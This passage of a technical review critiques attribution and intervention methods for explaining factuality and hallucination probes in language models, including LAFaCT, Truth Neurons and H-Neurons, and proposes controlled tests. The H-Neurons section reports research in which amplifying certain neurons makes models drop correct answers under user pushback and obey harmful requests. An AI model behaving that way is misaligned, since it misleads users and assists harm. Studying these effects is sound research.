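LAFaCT may be vulnerable to this because it uses unsigned scores. DeepLIFT multiplies the difference between a token's embedding and the padding embedding by a list of multipliers. If one token's embedding is twice as far from the padding embedding as another's, random multipliers of the same typical size will give its attribution about twice the norm. Some tokens could therefore rank higher with almost any classifier.

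Later results for DeepLIFT were more encouraging. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLIFT's maps of images did change when the network's weights were randomised. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified gradient × input to make its maps much more sensitive to the weights. On a network trained with random labels, the modification removed the outline of a handwritten 3 that the original method still showed.

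Randomisation tests are still used to check attribution methods. They can rule a method out, but passing them doesn't show that it is faithful. A method that turned the network's weights into random noise would also pass, because its maps would change whenever the weights did. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore goes too far when it takes low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation to suggest that they highlight what the model really sees.

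### Searching for an unknown confounder

The horse classifier was easy to diagnose once someone saw the copyright mark. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well attribution works when nobody knows what to look for. They added a confounder to the training images of only one class in each of three tasks: judging age from hand X-rays, detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. The confounder was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

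They counted a model as reliant on a confounder if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. A normal model did so less than 10% of the time. The researchers then compared attribution maps using a measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. These are the results for integrated gradients when the confounder was a tag:

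| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag-reliant model's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Tag-reliant model's map against normal model's map, both of an untagged image | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

On the dog pictures, the normal model's map matched the tag almost as closely as the tag-reliant model's did, so an analyst would have wrongly concluded that the normal model relied on the tag. The difference was clearer for hands, but the normal model's score of 0.46 was still far above the near-zero similarity of two unrelated images. When the confounder was a blurred background, all of the attribution methods performed poorly, even when the researchers knew about it.

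The last row of the table reports a test of whether a map of an ordinary image gives any warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that it doesn't. The two models' maps did differ, with similarity scores of only 0.35 to 0.39, but someone with only one model has nothing to compare its map with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a common way to evaluate explanation methods in this setting, and argues that some may detect unknown confounders after all.

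The 2022 experiments also included a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half of the conditions warned them about possible confounders. The median rating for a defective classifier was 4 when participants saw only its predictions and 3 when they also saw attribution maps, with or without the warning. The maps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median fell to 2 only among participants who had been warned and who used TCAV, which tests for concepts the user names in advance.

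These experiments used images, and text may be different. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues (2021), who found that how well attribution worked depended on the task, the confounder and other properties of the dataset. Like the hospital tag, names and numbers could stand out in a factuality probe's map whether or not the probe uses them to judge truth.

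### The question is missing from LAFaCT's map

LAFaCT scores only the answer's tokens, so its map can't show whether the proxy classifier relies on the question. Even if the proxy only recognised difficult questions, LAFaCT would still divide all of the Factual Criticality among the answer's tokens.

When Wang and colleagues included the question's tokens, AUROC fell by 3.8 to 4.8 points in four tests, for example from 0.882 to 0.835 on TruthfulQA with Llama 2. They took this to confirm that prompt tokens act as noise.

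The drop doesn't show that the proxy is independent of the question. Hidden states don't depend on later tokens, so the question's hidden states are the same whether a right or a wrong answer follows. Replacing some of the answer's hidden states with them would make the second network's task harder even if the proxy depended heavily on the question.

The softmax could also cause a drop. In the earlier example, four answer tokens had scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and LAFaCT kept the first two. If the input also includes a 30-token question in which every token scores 0, meaning that none of them affects the proxy, each question token still gets a small share, and together they get about 49%. LAFaCT then has to select at least 18 question tokens to reach 80% of the total.

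So the AUROC could fall either because the proxy relies heavily on the question or because it doesn't rely on it at all. Wang and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by reporting the size of the unnormalised scores for the question's tokens. They could also have tested the proxy on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.

### Missing controls

The high scores for the key tokens that GPT-4 marked are also hard to interpret, because these tokens are mostly content words, such as names, dates and numbers. A probe that measured familiarity or likelihood would often depend on the same words, because a word like "the" is usually easier for a model to predict than a surname.

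Content words might rank highly even if the proxy had learned nothing. The attribution runs through 16 layers of Llama-2 7B before it reaches the words, and those layers are the same whatever the proxy learned. If a name affects the last token's hidden state much more than "of" does, it will probably also have a larger effect on most functions of that state, including random ones.

Training the proxy on shuffled labels would test whether LAFaCT's token selection depends on what the proxy learns about truth or its correlates. Researchers would use this proxy to select tokens but train the second network on the correct labels. If LAFaCT's AUROC on TruthfulQA stayed near 0.88, the selection wouldn't depend on that learning. If the AUROC fell to around the 0.82 that LAFaCT gets from using all tokens, the proxy's training would matter. The same proxy could show whether key tokens score highly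 without any factuality signal. Wang and colleagues don't report this control.

They don't report results for randomly selected tokens either, though some of their other results partly make up for this. Selecting tokens by how uncertain the model was when it wrote them gave AUROCs of 0.824 to 0.838, close to the results for all tokens on arithmetic and up to three points better on TruthfulQA. So just giving the second network fewer tokens probably doesn't explain all of LAFaCT's advantage.

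Wang and colleagues got a puzzling result from a variant that attributed the proxy's output to the tokens' hidden states "in the corresponding layer" instead of to their embeddings. The proxy uses only the last token's hidden state in the middle layer. If the variant used that same layer, every other token would have a contribution of exactly zero, and LAFaCT would have no basis for choosing among them. Yet the AUROC was only 0.7 to 1.1 points lower in three tests and slightly higher in the fourth.

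The variant may have worked differently from its brief description. If not, an almost arbitrary selection of tokens did nearly as well as the full method, which would be surprising because using all tokens gave poor results. A random-token control would help distinguish between these explanations.

### The Stegosaurus error

One of LAFaCT's mistakes gives another hint about its signal. When asked whether *Stegosaurus* and *T. rex* lived closer together in time than *T. rex* and humans, a model wrongly answered that the two dinosaurs did. LAFaCT gave high scores to the words about time, which are the right ones to check, but classified the answer as true.

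Wang and colleagues suggest that the model firmly believed this common misconception, so its hidden states lacked "typical fabrication patterns". If so, LAFaCT detects signs that a model is making something up, which is different from detecting falsehood. This explanation fits Cheang and colleagues' finding that probes miss many errors in which a model relies on a learned association.

The explanation is a guess about one example, and Wang and colleagues didn't independently measure what the model "believed". Perhaps no probe could have caught the error. If the model had learned only the misconception, its hidden states might contain nothing that marks the answer as false. In that case, the example shows a limit of the model's knowledge as well as of the proxy. But the map doesn't reveal the problem, since it would highlight the words about time whether the probe was responding to the accuracy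 of the dates or to signs of invention.

### High attribution without a causal effect

Attribution to named features would avoid some of the ambiguity of a token map, but changing a feature with a high score still may not change the result. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides a counterexample from a different task. The researchers added a vector representing a concept, such as bread, to the hidden states of Gemma3-27B, asked the model whether it detected an "injected thought", and then looked for the internal features behind its answer.

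They used transcoders, which break a layer's calculation into many separate features, and scored each feature f by how strongly it pushed the output towards "Yes" rather than "No":

score = d_f · (u_Yes − u_No) × a_f

Here a_f is the feature's activation, d_f is the direction it adds to the hidden state, and u_Yes and u_No are the directions that raise the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", respectively. This method, direct logit attribution, measures only a feature's direct effect on the output.

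The researchers tested whether the 200 features with the highest positive scores caused the model to answer "Yes". Resetting these features to the values they had without an injected concept didn't meaningfully change the detection rate. When the researchers copied the features' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model almost never reported a detection.

By contrast, resetting the 200 most negative features, which push towards "No", reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. An injected concept normally suppresses these features and so removes the default answer of "No", and resetting them restores it.

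One reason for the mismatch may be that a feature can push strongly towards "Yes" with or without an injection, so resetting it would change very little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers say the injection did activate some of the positive features. Later layers may also have cancelled their effect, which a score based only on the direct route would miss. DeepLIFT follows the indirect routes too, so this failure doesn't directly apply to LAFaCT.

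The attribution scores helped the researchers find the features that mattered, but the scores alone did not show that the negative features had a large effect and the positive ones had none.

In the same experiments, the signal was spread across too many features for any short list to capture. Earlier in the network, a much larger group of features responded to the injected concept and suppressed the "No" features. Detection fell gradually, from 38.6% to 13.8%, as the researchers reset about 441,000 of these features, and no small subset was necessary for detection.

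## Experiments that change the input or the activations

In an intervention, researchers change a word, an attention weight or an activation and measure the effect. Attribution only predicts such effects, and the predictions can be wrong, as they were for the highest-scoring features in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

Researchers sometimes base causal claims on attribution alone. In *HalluSAE*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary (here, about 30 active features out of 131,072). They score each feature by how strongly it pushes the output towards a wrong answer and away from the correct one, then train a probe on the top 100. They call these features "mechanistically responsible" for errors, but none of the method's three stages changes a feature to test whether the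 answer changes.

### Three effects of removing a feature

Removing a feature from the hidden states can change the score of an existing probe, the language model's answer, or the accuracy of a new probe trained on the altered states. Each of these effects can occur without the others. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always have the same value. The probe uses only number A, and the model's later layers use only number B. Setting A to zero drops the probe's AUROC to 0.5 but doesn't change the model's answers, and a retrained probe does as well as before by using B. Setting B to zero changes the answers but doesn't affect the original probe's score.

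A change in the existing probe's score shows what that probe relies on, which is what LAFaCT's definition of factuality signals is about. A change in the model's answer shows what the model uses. The accuracy of a retrained probe shows what information remains after the change.

### Blocking information from the question

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) intervened on the score of a logistic regression probe. They tested 12 models: six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four instruction-tuned models and two Qwen3 reasoning models. They used 2,000 training and 2,000 test questions from each of PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

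GPT-4o marked the key words in each example. For "What is the capital of South Carolina?", these are "South Carolina" and "capital" in the question and "Columbia" in the answer. Luo and colleagues then measured how much the probe's loss depended on attention to the question's key words:

S(i, j) = |A(i, j) × ∂L/∂A(i, j)|

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j, and L is the probe's loss. The score is gradient × input applied to attention weights. On two Llama models, the distribution of scores had two peaks, one near zero and one much higher. The researchers inferred that some probe decisions depend on information flowing from the question to the answer, while others depend on the answer alone.

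The peak near zero could also come from saturation. The gradient of the loss contains the factor p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, so confident, correct decisions have low saliency even if they depend heavily on the question.

Blocking attention avoids this problem because it needs no gradients. For a probe at layer k, Luo and colleagues zeroed all attention from later tokens to the question's key words in layers 1 to k. They called the probe's prediction question-anchored if it flipped and answer-anchored if it didn't.

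In every type of model, the probe's probability shifted substantially for question-anchored decisions and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones. The paper shows the sizes of the shifts only in charts, whose axes run to 80 percentage points for Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. When the researchers blocked random words in the question instead of the key words, the shifts were much smaller, on axes that run to between 10 and 30 points. So the key words matter more than the rest of the question.

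However, the gap between the two groups comes partly from the sorting rule. Suppose every answer starts with a score of 0.8, and blocking the question is equally likely to lower it by any amount from 0 to 0.6. Only drops of more than 0.3 flip the verdict. The answers that flip will have an average drop of 0.45 and the others 0.15, a threefold difference from a single mechanism. The nearly flat lines that Luo and colleagues found for answer-anchored decisions are harder to explain this way, so I would not dismiss the distinction, but the experiment doesn't show that decisions fall into two distinct types.

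### Whether either pathway tracks truth

In a second experiment, which tests more directly whether probes track truth, Luo and colleagues kept correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with the subject of another question. If "South Carolina" becomes "Ohio", the answer "Columbia" becomes wrong, and a probe that tracks truth should now classify it as incorrect.

Question-anchored verdicts flipped far more often than answer-anchored ones, and more often than when the researchers replaced random tokens. This is a problem for answer-anchored decisions, because when the answer changed from right to wrong, the probe usually still classified it as correct.

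The researchers also removed the question and ran the model on the answer alone. Answer-anchored scores stayed about the same. "Columbia" isn't true or false without a question, so a score that barely changes when the question is removed must come from something else, perhaps how familiar or likely the words are. But a longer answer can make a claim of its own, such as that the city houses the South Carolina State House, and a probe could track the truth of that claim without tracking whether the answer fits the question.

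Question-anchored decisions pass a test that any truth-tracking probe must pass. A probe that measured how strongly "Columbia" is associated with the place in the question would also pass, because a randomly chosen place rarely has a strong link to Columbia. A harder test would swap in a subject with a strong but misleading link to the answer, such as Obama when the answer is Chicago. Luo and colleagues could also have started from wrong answers and changed the question to make them right.

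Question-anchored answers were more often correct and, on PopQA, were about more popular subjects. The paper concludes that the probe's signal comes from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and from the answer when it doesn't. This fits the earlier evidence on recall, but it could also result from sorting answers by whether blocking flips the probe's verdict. An answer probably looks like a guess when the model has no access to its subject, so blocking may push most scores towards "hallucination". In that case only answers that the probe first accepted could flip, and those would be more accurate with any decent probe. The charts don't separate flips by direction.

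Another probe predicted from the unaltered hidden states which group a decision belonged to, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three models. The paper calls this self-awareness, but the result shows only that the distinction can be decoded from the hidden states. If the flips do mostly go in one direction, the original probe's score would already predict the group well.

The distinction has practical value. On Llama-3-8B, an ordinary probe averaged 0.797 over the four datasets. Training one probe for each group and weighting the probes by the predicted group raised this to 0.833. Combining two ordinary probes gave only 0.809, so having two classifiers doesn't explain all of the gain. Adjusting the attention between answer and question gave 0.860, though this method also trains extra parameters on the labels.

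### Setting "truth neurons" to zero

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, changed the language model itself and measured its answers. A neuron here is a single number inside a layer's calculation. The researchers gave the model each TruthfulQA question with a correct and a false answer, labelled A and B in random order. They used integrated gradients to calculate how much each neuron contributed to the probability of the right letter and of the wrong one. They then looked for neurons that consistently contributed more to the right letter, using half the data to shortlist them and the other half to test them statistically.

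They then set these neurons to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. The table gives accuracy in percent on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark that played no part in choosing the neurons:

| Model | Neurons | TruthfulQA, unaltered | Random neurons at zero | Truth neurons at zero | MMLU, unaltered | MMLU, truth neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
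| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 58.6 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 44.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 43.3 | 61.3 | 53.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 181 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 44.7 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.9 | 61.9 | 49.4 | 58.7 | 55.7 |

Intervening on 37 neurons lowers Llama-3.1-8B's score by almost 19 points, while intervening on 37 random neurons does not lower it. The model therefore relies on these neurons for the task, but it is much less clear whether they represent truth.

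Three of the models fell to within a point of 50%, the score from guessing between two answers, as one would expect if they had lost the ability to pick an option. OLMo-2-7B started near 50% on TruthfulQA and lost little there, but it fell to 28.1% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so the change seems to have damaged the model generally. Only Llama-3.1-8B fell well below 50%. It may have come to prefer the false answers, which in TruthfulQA are often popular misconceptions, or some of its replies may no longer have counted as valid.

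Li and colleagues also found lower accuracy on TriviaQA in all six models, and take this as evidence that the neurons encode truth in general. But they had converted TriviaQA to a choice between two answers, so in all three benchmarks the model has to turn a preference into a letter. Neurons that turn preferences into letters would look like truth neurons in every test. Asking the models to pick the longer of two answers would help distinguish the two kinds of neuron, because losing a truth neuron shouldn't affect that choice.

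The control is also imperfect. The researchers selected neurons with large contributions but drew the control neurons uniformly at random, so the control neurons may have been far less active. They also tuned the selection threshold by hand for each model, after finding that strict thresholds had little effect and loose ones harmed the model's ability to follow instructions. The size of the drop therefore depends partly on the threshold they chose.

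### Scaling neurons found by a classifier

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, selected neurons by a classifier's weights instead of by attribution. They asked models each TriviaQA question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output at the answer's tokens. They then trained a logistic regression on these contributions, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights, which indicate a hallucination, "H-Neurons". These made up at most 0.035% of a model's neurons.

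The classifiers were 70% to 84% accurate on new TriviaQA answers. Four of the six exceeded 86% on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, but the one for Llama-3.1-8B got only 43.1%, below the 50.6% for a classifier built on random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the H-Neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted false premises, followed misleading passages, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and obeyed harmful requests. All four generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of scaling, going from 0 to 3 changed the rates by roughly seven to nine points. The researchers suspect that some curves went up and down because strong amplification pushes activations outside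 their normal range.

They conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply with the user rather than factual errors as such. This result is valuable for understanding what a hallucination classifier relies on, because the intervention points to something other than the label the classifier was trained on. It also seems at odds with the bracket test by von Klinski and colleagues. Their probes scored obedient answers as more likely to be *true*, whereas here the neurons linked to compliance signal a hallucination. "Compliance" probably covers both following a formatting rule and supplying an answer when the model has none, which are different behaviors.

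The selection of questions doesn't control for recall, so a classifier could separate the two sets by detecting whether the model recalled anything. The choice of how many neurons to keep also favoured groups of neurons that could be removed without the model doing badly on TriviaQA. This makes the intervention safer, but it also makes the chosen neurons unlikely to be ones the model needs to produce true answers.

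### Masking the words behind a probe's score

Of these studies, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, come closest to LAFaCT, because they trace a probe's direction back to tokens and then remove the tokens. Their method splits every hidden state into one part for each input token and carries the parts through the layers, holding the attention weights and neuron activations at their actual values. Since the parts add up to the hidden state, their products with the probe's weights add up too:

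w·h = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·hₙ

Each term is one token's contribution to the probe's score before the constant is added and the logistic function is applied. The terms sum exactly to that score, but because the calculation holds attention fixed, they omit each token's effect on where the model attends.

Hong and colleagues put false information in the prompt and measured the model's accuracy after masking some of the tokens. Their method, DePass, masks the tokens that contributed most to the probe's "untruthful" score. They compared it with TACS, an earlier method that masks tokens whose own hidden states a probe classifies as untruthful, and masked the same number of tokens with each. On CounterFact, a set of factual statements to complete, Llama-2-7B was 57.5% accurate without the false information and 10.2% with it. TACS raised accuracy to 25.7% and DePass to 43.1%. With DePass, Llama-3.1-8B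 recovered almost completely, from 3.3% to 59.2%, compared with 60.6% without the false information. DePass beat TACS in 10 of 12 comparisons, losing only on TruthfulQA with the two small Qwen models.

DePass and TACS mask the same number of tokens, so DePass's lead is good evidence that its attribution finds more of the words that mislead the model. The lead doesn't show much about why the probe reacts to those words. Masking the false answer in the prompt will help regardless of why the probe picked it, and a probe that reacted to surprising words would often pick the same ones. The main comparison also doesn't include random masking, so it can't show how much accuracy would recover from deleting any part of the false passage. A better test of truth-tracking would put surprising but true information in the prompt and check whether the probe masks it, as a surprise detector would but a truth-tracking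 probe should not.

### Removing a suspected confounder from the probe

Researchers can also remove a confounder from the classifier instead of changing the model's input. Marks, Rager and colleagues proposed a method for this, SHIFT, in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). Their main example was a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They used attribution to find the sparse-autoencoder features that the classifier depended on, looked at text that activated each one, and switched off those that seemed to be about gender. The classifier then sorted people mainly by profession, and retraining it without those features improved it further. They did not need biographies of male nurses or female professors for training.

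SHIFT depends on a person recognising which features are irrelevant. This is fairly easy for gender and profession, but would be much harder for a factuality probe, where a feature that responds to well-known names might reflect familiarity, knowledge or both. A confounder can also be spread over many weak features that nobody thinks to remove, like those that let a model detect injected thoughts.

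Concept erasure removes a direction from the hidden states without anyone having to interpret features. In the simplest version, researchers take the average hidden state of answers with the unwanted property and subtract the average of those without it. If u is this difference, scaled to length 1, each hidden state becomes

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Both groups now have the same average, so a logistic regression trained to tell them apart will have weights of zero, given enough data. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible.

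Erasure can remove too much. In the earlier two-feature example, true answers are higher by 1 on the truth feature and by 2 on the confounder. If the answers with a strong confounder are also the true ones, the difference between the averages is (1, 2). Erasing that direction leaves only the direction (2, −1), along which the gap between true and false answers is

2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0

A retrained probe would score 0.5, and the researchers might conclude that the model had no truth feature, when in fact they had just erased it. If they instead estimate the confounder's direction by comparing answers with the same truth label, the difference is (0, 2). Erasing that direction leaves the truth feature intact, and the retrained probe scores 0.76.

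It can also remove too little. Suppose a number in the hidden state is near 0 for short answers and either 2 or −2, equally often, for long ones. Both groups average 0, so the erasure removes nothing, even though a two-layer network like LAFaCT's proxy classifier can easily tell them apart.

### A step-by-step test

A research team that wanted to know what LAFaCT's proxy classifier relies on in trivia answers could combine these methods:

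1. **Train the proxy** and measure its AUROC on new answers.
2. **Train a control** of the same design on shuffled labels.
3. **Attribute both scores to tokens.** Mask the proxy's top-ranked tokens, then an equal number of random ones, and compare how far its score moves.
4. **Form a hypothesis.** If the top tokens are mostly names, the proxy might be measuring how strongly the name in the question is associated with the one in the answer. The number of Wikipedia articles that mention both gives a measure that doesn't depend on the model.
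5. **Hold the association fixed.** For each question, pair a true answer with a false one that has an equally strong association.
6. **Reverse it.** Pair each true answer with a false one that has a stronger association, as Chicago might have for Obama's birthplace.
7. **Remove the feature and retrain.** Estimate the association's direction from answers with the same truth label, erase it, train a new proxy, and repeat steps 5 and 6.

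The two-feature example shows why the team needs both kinds of pair. When the two answers have the same confounder value, the confounder cancels out. The true answer's proxy score is then higher by 1 on average, and the difference has a variance of 2, so the proxy ranks the true answer higher with probability Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. When the false answer's confounder is higher by 2, the average difference is 1 − 4 = −3, and the probability falls to Φ(−3/√2), or 0.02.

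| Measurement | Truth feature and confounder | Confounder only |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on ordinary new answers | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| True answer ranked higher, confounder fixed | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| True answer ranked higher, confounder reversed | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Reversed pairs after erasure and retraining | 0.76 | 0.50 |

Reversed pairs reveal the confounder, but they barely distinguish a proxy that also has a truth feature from one that doesn't. Fixed pairs do distinguish the two, and about 100 would be enough in this example, since a proxy performing at chance would get 50 right, give or take 5.

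With real pairs, the team would also have to match length and likelihood, because a difference in either could produce the result. It should check separately that the model has learned each fact.

The table gives what each outcome would imply for the six premises behind the strong reading:

| Outcome | Implication |
|---|---|
| The proxy doesn't beat chance on new answers | Premise 1 doesn't apply, and there is no signal to trace |
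| The control's top tokens are much the same as the proxy's | The ranking gives no support to premise 6, because it doesn't depend on what the proxy learned |
| Masking the top tokens moves the score no more than masking random ones | Premise 5 or premise 6 is false |
| The proxy is at chance on fixed pairs | Premise 3 is false for this proxy |
| The proxy beats chance on fixed pairs but ranks reversed pairs backwards | Premise 3 is partly true: the proxy has some other useful feature, but the confounder outweighs it |
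| The proxy beats chance on both | Premise 3 survives for this confounder |
| The retrained proxy beats chance on reversed pairs | The hidden states contain another useful feature, whether or not the original proxy used it |
| The retrained proxy is at chance | Either there was no other feature or the erasure removed it, so premise 3 remains open for other proxies |
| The results hold on a new task with its own fixed and reversed pairs | Premise 4 gains support |
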